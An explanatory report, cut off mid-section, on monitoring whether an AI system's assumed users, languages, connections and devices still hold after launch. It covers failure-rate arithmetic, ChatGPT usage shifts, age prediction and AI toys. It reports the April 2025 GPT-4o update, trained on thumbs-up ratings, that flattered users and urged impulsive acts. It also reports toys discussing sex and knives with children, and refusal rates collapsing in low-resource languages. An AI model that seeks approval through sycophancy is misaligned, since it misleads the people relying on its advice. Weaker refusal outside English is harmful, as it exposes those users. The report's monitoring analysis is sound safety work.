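# Checking after launch whether an AI system's assumed users, languages, connections and devices still hold

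## What is a deployment-context assumption, and how can it be written so that it can be checked?

Before releasing an AI system, developers test it with questions from certain kinds of people, in certain languages, sent over a certain kind of network to certain machines. The results describe how safe the system is under those conditions. After launch, the conditions can change even if the system doesn't, making a figure that was accurate at release inaccurate.

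Checking whether deployment assumptions still hold is part of post-deployment monitoring, the measurement of AI systems already in use. The field is young. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on it, with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that participants agreed on the need for monitoring but had few proven methods and no common vocabulary. Some of their questions were very basic. One participant asked what assumptions everybody was starting from, and another asked whether anyone had set a baseline.

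The deployment context is the set of conditions in which people use a system, which here means its users, languages, network connections and devices. A deployment-context assumption is a statement about those conditions that a safety claim depends on. For example, "Most of our users live in cities" is a deployment-context assumption, and needs monitoring, only if some safety claim would no longer hold if the statement were false.

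A chatbot's developer might make one assumption about each of the four parts. The users are adults, so the developer tested no conversations with children. Four in five conversations are in English, so most of the test questions were too. Every message reaches the company's server, where a filter screens the reply for dangerous content. Every phone, including cheaper ones, runs the version of the model that the developer tested, not a smaller copy.

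### The arithmetic behind a test result

To see how a change in context alters safety, split use into groups. A group is a part of real use that a team measures separately, such as speakers of one language or owners of one type of phone. Each group $g$ has a share of use, $w_g$, and a failure rate, $r_g$, which is the share of its interactions in which the system does something its safety tests count as a failure. If the groups do not overlap and the shares add up to 100%, the overall failure rate is

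$$R=\sum_g w_g \times r_g$$

Each share is a fraction of interactions, not of people. A tenth of the users can easily produce a third of the conversations, and in that case the formula uses one third.

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a chatbot on conversations that are 80% English and 20% other languages, and finds failure rates of 0.5% in English and 2% in the other languages. A year after launch, English accounts for only 45% of use.

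| Group | Failure rate | Share in testing | Adds to R | Share a year later | Adds to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.5% | 80% | 0.4 points | 45% | 0.225 points |
| Other languages | 2% | 20% | 0.4 points | 55% | 1.1 points |
| All use | | 100% | 0.8% | 100% | 1.325% |

The model has not changed, but 13,250 of every million conversations now fail, compared with the 8,000 implied by the test results. A team that checked only each group's failure rate would not notice the increase, because both rates are the same as in testing. This is a mix change, in which the groups' failure rates stay the same but their shares of use change.

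The old result can also become wrong through a within-group change, where one group's failure rate changes but the mix of groups stays the same. For example, English speakers might begin to ask about medicine doses, which the chatbot handles badly. If that doubles the English failure rate to 1%, R rises to 1.2% at the original 80/20 split.

If the tests left out a group, their results can only give a range for R. Suppose a tenth of conversations are now in Amharic, which was not tested, while the other nine-tenths keep the original mix and failure rates. Those nine-tenths contribute 0.72% to R. Amharic contributes 10% of an unknown failure rate, so R could be anywhere from 0.72% to 10.72%. Recalculating the old results can't narrow that range, so someone has to test the chatbot in Amharic.

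Mix changes and within-group changes often arrive together, and for groups with a known failure rate the formula separates them. With primes for the new values,

$$R'-R=\sum_g (w'_g-w_g)\,r_g+\sum_g w'_g\,(r'_g-r_g)$$

The left-hand sum is the effect of the change in mix, and the right-hand sum is the effect of the change in failure rates. If the chatbot's use moves to 45/55 and its failure rate in other languages also rises to 3%, R goes from 0.8% to 1.875%. Of that 1.075-point rise, 0.525 points come from the mix and 0.55 from the higher failure rate. The split is partly a convention, because weighting the change in failure rates by the old shares would instead attribute 0.875 points to the mix and 0.2 to the failure rate, with the same total.

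How finely a team divides its users into groups affects whether it can tell why the failure rate changed. For example, "other languages" might be four-fifths French, with a failure rate of 1%, and one-fifth Swahili, with a failure rate of 6%, which gives an average of 2%. If the two become equally common, the average rises to 3.5%, and a team that records only "other languages" will look for a fault in the model when the cause is a change in the mix of languages within that group. With the same broad label, the team would also miss the Amharic speakers and assign them a failure rate that nobody has measured in their language.

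### Covariate shift and concept drift

Machine-learning researchers have older names for some of this. If X is the input to a system and Y is the correct output, covariate shift is a change in P(X), how often each kind of input arrives, while P(Y|X), the relation between an input and its correct output, stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, uses "feature drift" for any change in P(X).

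A pure mix change is a covariate shift. An untested group is an extreme case, because its inputs had no chance of appearing in the test set. A change within a group can be a covariate shift, concept drift or neither. The questions about doses are a covariate shift within the English group. If a health authority lowers the recommended dose of a drug, so that an answer that was right in March is wrong in June, that is concept drift. If the company swaps in a compressed model, the failure rate may well change, but neither term applies because the inputs and the right answers are unchanged.

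Leest and colleagues observe that feature drift can be benign, whereas concept drift usually damages performance. The formula shows why feature drift can be benign. If English and the other languages both had a failure rate of 1%, R would be 1% at any mix. A shift in the mix matters only to the extent that the groups differ in $r_g$, so an alarm that sounds at every change in the users will mostly waste people's time. Leest and colleagues describe a shopping site where page visits by younger users suddenly fall. The cause could be a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's sale or a broken data feed. The statistics look alike in all three cases, but the engineer should wait in the first, retrain the model in the second and repair the feed in the third.

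### Where developers write their assumptions down

Teams often barely write down their deployment-context assumptions. Leest and colleagues describe engineers who base monitoring rules on their own judgement, such as an alert when the fraction of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent, and record their reasoning only in Slack conversations or personal notes. Whoever takes over the system then inherits the alert without knowing which assumption it is meant to check.

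The simplest formal record is an intended-use statement, a sentence or two that names a system's purpose and its users. It includes no numbers. For example, "for adults with minor illnesses" doesn't specify how many teenagers can use the system before the safety evidence stops applying. A model card, a short document that a developer publishes alongside a model, can supply the $r_g$ in the formula by reporting test results for separate groups. A reader still needs the share of use that the developer expected of each group, and a limit on how far those shares may move.

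NIST goes further in its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The *Map* part of the accompanying playbook deals with context, including the types of users and their expectations, the settings in which an organisation will deploy the system, and the system's assumptions and limitations. NIST also suggests recording the conditions that lie outside the intended use, and any connections to external networks. It suggests that organisations set up processes to verify that their assumptions about deployment contexts "continue to be accurate and sufficiently complete". Accuracy and completeness need separate checks, since a recorded 80/20 language split can be inaccurate even if no language is missing, and a list of languages can be incomplete because it omits Amharic. But NIST gives no indicator or threshold for this verification, so an organisation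 could follow the suggestion by holding a yearly meeting. NIST is updating the framework and plans to revise the playbook afterwards.

Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, offer a fuller procedure with six stages: Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn and Extend. In the first stage, evaluators ask the people closest to a deployment what they expect and fear from it, and write up the answers as a "context brief". In the middle stages, they turn the brief into a test plan, run trials with real participants, analyse the results and explain them to decision-makers. The last stage is continuous monitoring, whose findings feed into a new round of context specification, so that the brief changes when the setting does. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a classroom chatbot on which teachers and pupils might come to rely too heavily. Monitoring would cover,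 among other things, staff training and technical infrastructure at the school level, and the curriculum and make-up of the class at the classroom level. Schwartz and colleagues concede that the approach is slower and more expensive than automated testing, but it can add assumptions to the list that nobody in engineering had thought of.

A safety case ties each assumption to the claim that needs it. It is a structured argument that a system is safe, with a claim at the top, evidence beneath it, and the assumptions that let the evidence support the claim. For the invented chatbot the claim might be that fewer than 1% of conversations fail. The evidence is the pair of tested failure rates, 0.5% and 2%. The evidence supports the claim only while English keeps a large enough share of use, and the formula gives the share. If English accounts for a fraction $w$ of conversations, then in percent

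$$R=0.5w+2(1-w)=2-1.5w$$

which stays under 1 as long as $w$ is more than two-thirds. So the assumption reads: languages other than English make up less than a third of conversations. Anyone with a week of usage data can check that. (The argument also needs the two failure rates to hold, which is a separate assumption and a harder one to check.)

At 55% the assumption is false. The claim might still be true if the model now does better in French than it did in testing. But the developer no longer has an argument that the system is safe, and only a new measurement can show whether it still is.

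### The operational design domain

Makers of self-driving vehicles have the most developed way of writing down a context, the operational design domain (ODD), which describes the operating conditions a driving system is designed for. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, a specification for the British Standards Institution (BSI), sorts these conditions into scenery, such as roads and traffic lights; environmental conditions, chiefly the weather; and dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle itself. It also specifies units, including millimetres of rain per hour and lux of light. One of its examples is a vehicle that may drive at up to 70 mph when there is no rain and at up to 40 mph when there is. Unlike "drives safely in good weather", this condition can be checked with a rain sensor and a speedometer.

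Khastgir also requires the vehicle to monitor conditions as it drives. When conditions are about to leave the permitted range, the vehicle can switch to a reduced mode, ask a human driver to take over, or bring itself to a safe stop. These are fallbacks, actions a system takes when a condition or component it needs is missing.

ISO followed with an international standard, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023). BSI has since reworked its own document into a guide to applying the ISO standard, *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025). The ISO standard classes a vehicle's data connection as an environmental condition and gives it its own clause, next to those on weather, airborne particles and lighting.

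The United Nations rules are less developed on this point. UN News (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had adopted a regulation requiring automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. According to a law firm's summary of the draft rules, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer's ODD must describe geographic limits, types of road, weather and lighting, and other road users. Manufacturers must also monitor vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events. But in May 2026 the responsible working group listed connectivity and a taxonomy for ODDs among the topics that the original rules do not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

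ISO distinguishes three domains that discussions of chatbots tend to conflate. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers built the system for. The target operational domain is the place where someone intends to deploy it and the conditions that occur there. The current operational domain is the vehicle's surroundings at a given moment. For a chatbot, these correspond roughly to the tested context, the market the company launches in, and the current conversation. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD will cover everything in the target domain, so it emphasizes an objective boundary and a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it.

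The scheme only partly carries over. Khastgir leaves the human driver out of the ODD, and neither document has a top-level category for users or languages. ISO covers conditions inside the vehicle, the closest equivalent to devices, in an informative annex. The checks also work differently. A car can detect whether it is raining now, but finding out whether a third of all conversations are in languages other than English requires counting conversations over days or weeks, then using a statistical test to rule out noise.

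### An assumption register

An assumption register is a list that gives each assumption an indicator, a threshold, an owner and an action. It applies the ODD's precision to all four parts of the context. The example below is for an invented health-advice assistant that people use through a phone app. It starts from four sentences typical of product documents.

| Part of the context | Vague version | Checkable version, with threshold | Indicator | Owner | Action if it fails |
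|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | "Our users are adults." | Under-18s account for at most 2% of conversations in any month. | Age on the account, compared with a monthly survey in the app | Clinical safety lead | Refer under-18s to a nurse helpline; test the assistant on teenagers' questions |
| Languages | "Most people write in English." | Other languages make up at most 30% of conversations in any week, and no untested language exceeds 0.5%. | Automatic language label on each conversation | Head of evaluation | Recalculate R with current shares; test each new language |
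| Connections | "People are online when they use it." | At least 99.5% of questions about symptoms get a complete answer within 15 seconds. | Log on the phone, which the app uploads when it reconnects | Reliability lead | Show emergency advice stored in the app; find the networks responsible |
| Devices | "It runs on any modern phone." | At least 98% of conversations use a phone type, app version and model file on the tested list. | Phone type, app version and model-file identifier, sent with each conversation | Mobile engineering lead | Move untested phones to the model on the server; run the safety tests on them |

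The phone has to keep the connection log because a server has no record of messages that never reach it, so a measurement taken at the server would show an excellent connection even during an outage. Each owner is a named role, whatever duties the law places on the company as a whole, because an alert sent to everybody usually goes unanswered.

The 30% for languages comes from the earlier calculation. If the assistant has the same failure rates as the invented chatbot and the same 1% ceiling, the true limit is a third. At 30%, R is 0.95%, which leaves the team a little time to act.

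The 2% threshold for under-18s is less well supported. Nobody has tested the assistant on them, so all of their conversations could fail, which would add two points to R, twice the ceiling. The threshold makes sense only together with a judgement about how many of these conversations could fail. If clinicians are confident that no more than one in ten would, under-18s add at most 0.2 points. That judgement is also an assumption and should have its own row.

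Even then, every row can pass while the safety claim fails, because the team sets each threshold separately. If other languages are at 30% and under-18s at 2%, both just within their limits, R is 0.98 × 0.95% + 0.02 × 10%, or about 1.13%. The register therefore also needs an entry for R itself, which somebody recalculates from current shares every month. It needs a limit on each group's failure rate too, because R is an average and can hide a high failure rate in a small group. A group with 1% of use and a 20% failure rate adds only 0.2 percentage points to R, even though the assistant is plainly dangerous for the people in that group.

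The indicator for users is the weakest entry in the table. Software can identify a language from a few sentences, and a phone can report its model number, but people mistype their ages, lie about them, or hand the phone to a child. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops also said developers often do not know whether the people using a system are children, doctors or carers for the elderly, and that who the users are changes how much harm a failure can do.

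## How do the users change after launch, and what does that do to safety?

The formula for R counts every failure as equally bad. To allow for differences in harm between users, give each group a third number, $h_g$, the average harm that one failure does to someone in the group. The expected harm per interaction is then

$$H=\sum_g w_g \times r_g \times h_g$$

Suppose adults have 98% of a chatbot's conversations and encounter a failure in 1% of them, while children have the other 2% and encounter a failure in 3%. Suppose also that a failure does 1 unit of harm to an adult and 10 to a child. In 10,000 conversations, there are 104 failures, which do 158 units of harm. If the children's share rises to 10%, there are 120 failures and 390 units of harm. Failures rise by 15%, which a team could mistake for noise, but the harm is about two and a half times as large.

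The 10 is invented, and any real value would be a judgement. Leaving out $h_g$ is also a judgement, because it assumes that a failure harms everyone equally.

### ChatGPT's users since 2022

The change in ChatGPT's users is the best documented of any AI system. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's economists and academic co-authors, reports that about 80% of active users had typically masculine first names in the first few months after the November 2022 release. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the share of typically feminine names as 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest. The study used software to sort about 1.5 million conversations so that no researcher had to read them.

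What people did with ChatGPT also changed. Between June 2024 and June 2025, daily messages on consumer plans rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion, and the share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Chatterji and colleagues found that most of the shift toward non-work use happened among people who already had accounts. A team would therefore record it as a within-group change if it grouped users by sign-up date, or as a mix change if it grouped conversations by purpose. Either way, the team would miss most of the shift if it retested the system only on what new users ask.

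The topics also changed quickly. In the year from July 2024, writing fell from 36% of use to 24%, technical help fell from 12% to around 5%, and searches for information rose from 14% to 24%. Messages in which people expressed views or feelings without asking for anything rose from just under 8% to 13.8%. If a set of test questions had matched real use in the summer of 2024, its share of technical questions would have been more than double the share in real use a year later.

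In the first quarter of 2026, people under 35 still sent the largest share of ChatGPT messages, but older users' share was growing, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). In the same quarter, the Dominican Republic and Haiti each climbed nine places in a ranking of countries by messages per person, and Japan climbed eight. By August, the over-35s' share had risen over the year in nearly every country, and by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

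The June update, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), reports that weekly users have grown fastest in Africa and Asia, relative to each region's level in July 2023, and that over half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. It also follows individual accounts over time. Six months after signing up, people were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The task figure is weaker evidence of change than it looks, because it counts every kind of task a person has ever tried and so can't fall. Both six-month figures are also limited to accounts opened between mid-October and the end of November 2025, because the sample starts too late to include earlier accounts and the data end before later ones reach six months. Even so, the growth in messages means that tests built on what people ask in their first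 week cover only the beginning of their use.

### How OpenAI infers gender and age

OpenAI doesn't ask users for their gender. Chatterji and colleagues compared the first names of 1.1 million users with lists that link names to genders, including American Social Security records and collections of Brazilian and Latin American names. They excluded names that were ambiguous, missing from the lists, or classified differently by different lists. The 52% with feminine names is therefore a share of classifiable names. If many new users live in countries whose names the lists cover poorly, the figure leaves those people out. Such errors are probably too small to explain the whole fall in masculine names, from about 80% to 48% by June 2025, but they might explain the small drop below 50%. Chatterji and colleagues conclude only that the gender gap "may have closed completely".

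The gender mix affects safety only if the groups differ, and the study found some differences in what they ask. People with typically feminine names sent relatively more messages about writing and practical guidance, while those with typically masculine names sent relatively more about technical help. None of OpenAI's usage reports gives failure rates for the two groups, so nobody can put those rates into the formula.

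Users report their own ages, and some don't give one. Among those who did, people aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages in the study. Chatterji and colleagues left out everyone who reported being under 18, and the June 2026 figures also exclude under-18s. OpenAI may have good privacy reasons for this, but it means nobody can use the published data to test an assumption that the users are adults. A 13-year-old who registered as 25 would also count as a young adult.

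### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training pushes the model to increase. People often prefer to be agreed with, so agreeable replies tend to get better ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

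Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of questions without any users, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance but did not use the results in release decisions. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health.

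The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also used to train the model. Adding more users to the test would not have fixed this weakness, because a model trained to win approval will score well on a measure of approval whether or not its advice is good.

OpenAI gave the numbers more weight than the testers' unease. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, staff had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions sent to the model with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

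In the same account OpenAI admitted that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a main focus. People can't have changed their habits much between Thursday and Sunday, so the sudden deterioration came from the model. The slower change in use determined how many of the bad replies reached people who were, say, wondering whether to stop taking a medicine.

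OpenAI published no failure rates for the episode, so this example uses invented ones to show how the two changes multiply. In this example, personal advice grows from 2% to 8% of conversations, and the update raises the rate of harmful agreement in those conversations from 1% to 5%. The table gives the number of harmful replies per 100,000 conversations of all kinds.

| | Personal advice is 2% of use | Personal advice is 8% of use |
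|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 80 |
| Updated model | 100 | 400 |

Restoring the old model brings the number down from 400 to 80. That is still four times the 20 that the developer would have found when it first tested that model, because a rollback doesn't change what people use the model for. OpenAI responded to both the change in the model and the change in its use, adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promising to treat personal advice with more care.

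It's hard to tell from outside how much use for personal advice had grown. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, averaged over about a year. Advice about health or a difficult decision could also fall under practical guidance, which stayed at roughly 29%. These figures don't show whether the share for personal advice was rising. But the total number of messages had grown almost sixfold in a year, so even a constant share would have meant nearly six times as many messages seeking personal advice. At 1.9%, there would have been about 50 million messages a day about relationships and personal reflection in June 2025.

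### Children and talking toys

OpenAI told the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, that nobody under 13 may use any of its models. Yet toymakers had built its technology into a teddy bear and, it appears, a stuffed rocket for children aged 3 to 12. The children got access through toys sold to their parents, not by lying about their age to use ChatGPT.

*Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a consumer group's annual report (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), describes four toys with chatbots inside. One could not hold an internet connection long enough to test. The researchers asked the other three about dangerous objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

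The bear, called Kumma, used GPT-4o by default. When asked where to find knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and recommended asking an adult. That is roughly the answer an adult who has just moved into a shared flat should get, but a four-year-old shouldn't get it. So when children start using a system, different replies count as failures. Reweighting the old test results won't help, because those tests scored this reply as correct. Someone has to score the replies again for a child.

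In short exchanges, all three toys tended to avoid questions about sex and drugs. In longer ones, Kumma discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up new ones itself. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. The rocket, whose maker also lists OpenAI as a supplier, kept to its limits even in long conversations, so the protections a toymaker adds evidently matter. A robot called Miko 3 forgot most of what its user had said from one prompt to the next, which made it a dull companion but also left little room for a conversation to drift.

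Adults asked the questions in all these tests, sometimes persistently, and Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to ask about sex in the same way. The questions about knives and matches are less open to this objection, because a small child could easily ask them. The team's results show that the toys can fail badly, but do not provide an estimate of $r_g$ for real children. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises parents, rated 27% of the replies in its own tests of AI toys as inappropriate, but that figure also depends on what the testers chose to ask.

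OpenAI suspended Kumma's maker, FoloToy, for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys. A year later the consumer group tested seven toys, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo's plastic bunny, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although Alilo had promised a rigorous review after the first. A stuffed panda from GoLabs listed ten places to look for knives.

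In November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent tests show they are safe. According to Daily Voice, they had found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, many advertised for three-year-olds but listed with an age setting of 16 to 18. Amazon replied that it requires other sellers' products to comply with the law, and eBay said it continually reviews its policies.

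OpenAI's usage policies require companies that build on its models to keep minors safe. OpenAI also offers these companies tools to detect harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toymakers have to use them. A rule like this lets a developer suspend a customer after a violation. To find out beforehand that children are using its model, the developer would have to check what its customers are selling.

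### Predicting users' ages

Children also use ordinary chatbots. Two-thirds of 9- to 17-year-olds have done so, and 40% mention ChatGPT, according to survey figures in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and over a billion by September 2026, so minors are probably around a tenth of the total.

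In January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate which ChatGPT accounts belong to minors. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the signals include the account's age, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. An account that looks like a minor's gets a restricted version of ChatGPT, with limits such as less graphic violence and no sexual or romantic role play. OpenAI says that accounts also get the restricted version when the prediction is uncertain. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, predictions can change later, so an adult can lose access to the unrestricted version after months of ordinary use. To get it back, the adult has to send a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company, which deletes the images within seven days.

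An age-prediction system can mistake a minor for an adult and give a child replies meant for adults. It can also mistake an adult for a minor, and the adult then either loses some functions or gives up some privacy to recover them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many adults resented having to give up privacy. Making the system more likely to classify users as minors reduces the first error but increases the second. Most people would accept annoying many adults to protect one child from harm, but how many depends on their values and on what the adult version allows.

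The Decoder, citing the *Journal*, reports that OpenAI's system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, which would be 12 million children a week if 100 million minors used it. OpenAI was then planning an "Adult Mode" that would permit erotic chats. Its own wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and in March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely. Erotic chats would have increased the harm to each child misclassified as an adult, even if the error rate had stayed at 12%.

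The reports on adults include complaints but no error rate, so this example assumes the system wrongly flags 5% of adults. Out of a billion users, it would correctly restrict 88 million minors and wrongly restrict 45 million adults. About a third of the people in the restricted version would be adults, even though the system classified 95% of adults correctly, because adults far outnumber minors.

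A team could also use such a system to check an assumption about how many of its users are minors, but not by reading off the share of flagged accounts. In the example the system flags 13.3% of users when 10% are minors, and it would flag 5% if there were no minors at all. If $p$ is the flagged share, $s$ the fraction of minors that the system catches and $f$ the fraction of adults that it flags by mistake, then the true share of minors is

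$$m=\frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

With $p$ = 13.3%, $s$ = 88% and $f$ = 5%, this gives the correct 10%. A team that wrongly believed $f$ to be 3% would get 12.1%. The team has to measure the two error rates on a sample of users whose ages it knows for certain. People who volunteer for an identity check would make a poor sample, because most of them are adults who want their access back.

Independent tests of the system have been discouraging. The Youth AI Safety Institute set up ChatGPT accounts registered to adults and used them over many days. None switched to the teenage version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Test accounts have little history, which may make them harder to classify than a real teenager's, but OpenAI has said it defaults to the restricted version when information is incomplete. The assessment does not give an error rate for real users.

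Correctly identifying a minor helps only if the restricted version is safer. The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its redesigned version for teenagers in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT still failed to refer users to help in more than a quarter of the mental-health conversations that called for it. When testers discussed suicidal thoughts on newly linked accounts, parents received no alert; they received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual role play.

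### When a hospital's patients change

Hospitals record each patient's date of birth, sex and diagnosis, so they don't need to guess who their patients are from first names or times of day. A change in the patients can still make a model unreliable. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at the University of Michigan Hospital, which used software from Epic Systems to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the model began to raise false alerts, and the hospital's committee on clinical AI turned it off.

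Finlayson and colleagues trace the problem to a change in patients' characteristics, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that would once have suggested a bacterial infection could now easily come from the virus. In the formula, the mix of patients had changed, and so had the failure rate among patients whose records looked the same. Recalculating the old test results with the new proportions of age and sex would have corrected only for the change in mix.

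The harm from a false alarm had changed too. It is small if a nurse can check the patient in a minute, but greater if the ward is full of people struggling to breathe. Staff who have answered many false alarms may also be slower to answer a real one. Turning the model off stopped the false alarms, along with any correct alerts it would have given.

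## What happens to safety when the language mix changes?

According to OpenAI, more than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English, and the most common of these languages in June 2026 were Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023.

Burmese speakers may still be a small part of the total, because a large percentage rise can start from a tiny share. OpenAI ranked only languages with at least a million active users, which leaves out smaller ones however fast they are growing. It also assigned each person only the one language they use in the most messages. Someone who writes in English at work and in Burmese at home may count only as an English user. The formula for R uses shares of interactions, so a team would do better to count conversations, even though software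 mislabels the language of some.

Safety research has not kept up with this growth. Four studies from 2026 compare AI systems across languages, and their main tests cover 30 languages between them. None includes Uzbek or Kazakh, and only one includes Burmese.

### Why safety differs between languages

Language models learn mostly from web text, and most of that text is in a few languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) classifies a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. The paper's six low-resource languages are Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba.

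Developers then train the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. They rarely do this safety training outside English, and only in a few high-resource languages when they do, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. For every other language, developers depend on the model to apply what it learned in English.

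That works only in part. A model that answers a harmful request in Amharic might not recognise the harm, or it might recognise the harm and answer anyway. To find out which, Aziz and colleagues recorded the activations of three models, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads a request. They averaged the activations for harmful and for harmless requests in ten high-resource languages, and used the difference between the averages as a scale of harmfulness. On that scale, harmful requests in low-resource languages still scored higher than harmless ones. In most languages, a harmful request picked at random outscored a harmless one more than 85% of the time. But the harmful requests scored lower than they did in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses.

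This suggests a repair that needs fairly little data. The researchers built a detector on the same scale, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, and used it to push the model towards refusing whatever the detector flagged. Across the six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from just under 10% to 12.7%. The model still failed to refuse about a third of the harmful requests. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model from another developer can't use it.

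Most chatbots also have a guard model, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe, and it has its own language problems. The Frontier Model Forum says it's unclear whether failures outside English come from the main model, the filters around it or both, and recommends testing them separately. Some developers say their guard models cover as many as 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) points out that much of the multilingual training data is machine-translated English safety data. Training data made of translated English insults may leave out the insults that Polish speakers actually use. People also mix two languages in one message, or write a language in a script other than its usual one. Much informal Hindi online, for example, is in Latin letters.

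### How large the gap is, and which way it runs

Aziz and colleagues found the largest gap between languages. They gave three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. In Burmese, Qwen refused 29.5% of them, Llama 40.2% and Gemma 54.9%. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals did not distinguish between the two.

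Aziz and colleagues counted only refusals, but the other replies weren't necessarily dangerous, because a weak model may produce nonsense in Amharic. However, the automated judge tended to label replies as refusals when human checkers did not, so the true refusal rates may be even lower.

Government AI institutes found a much smaller gap in a joint test led by Singapore. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested two open models, Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to talk a model out of its rules. People who knew the languages judged whether each reply was acceptable. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable and 73.7% of the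 other's (the institutes do not say which is which), and every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of English.

English was not always the safest language. On privacy, one model's acceptability rate was about 8% lower in English than in its best language, and the other model's was about 14% lower. A common fault in English was to give a warning and then supply the private information anyway. The institutes ran most tests only once and had few annotators for most languages, so small differences between languages deserve little weight.

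In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found more cases in which English was the least safe language. This was true of 22 of the 61 configurations they tested. The configurations were commercial models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), with each model counted several times at settings that make its replies more or less random. The researchers gave each configuration 315 prompts in each of ten languages and sampled ten replies to each prompt, for 1.9 million replies in all.

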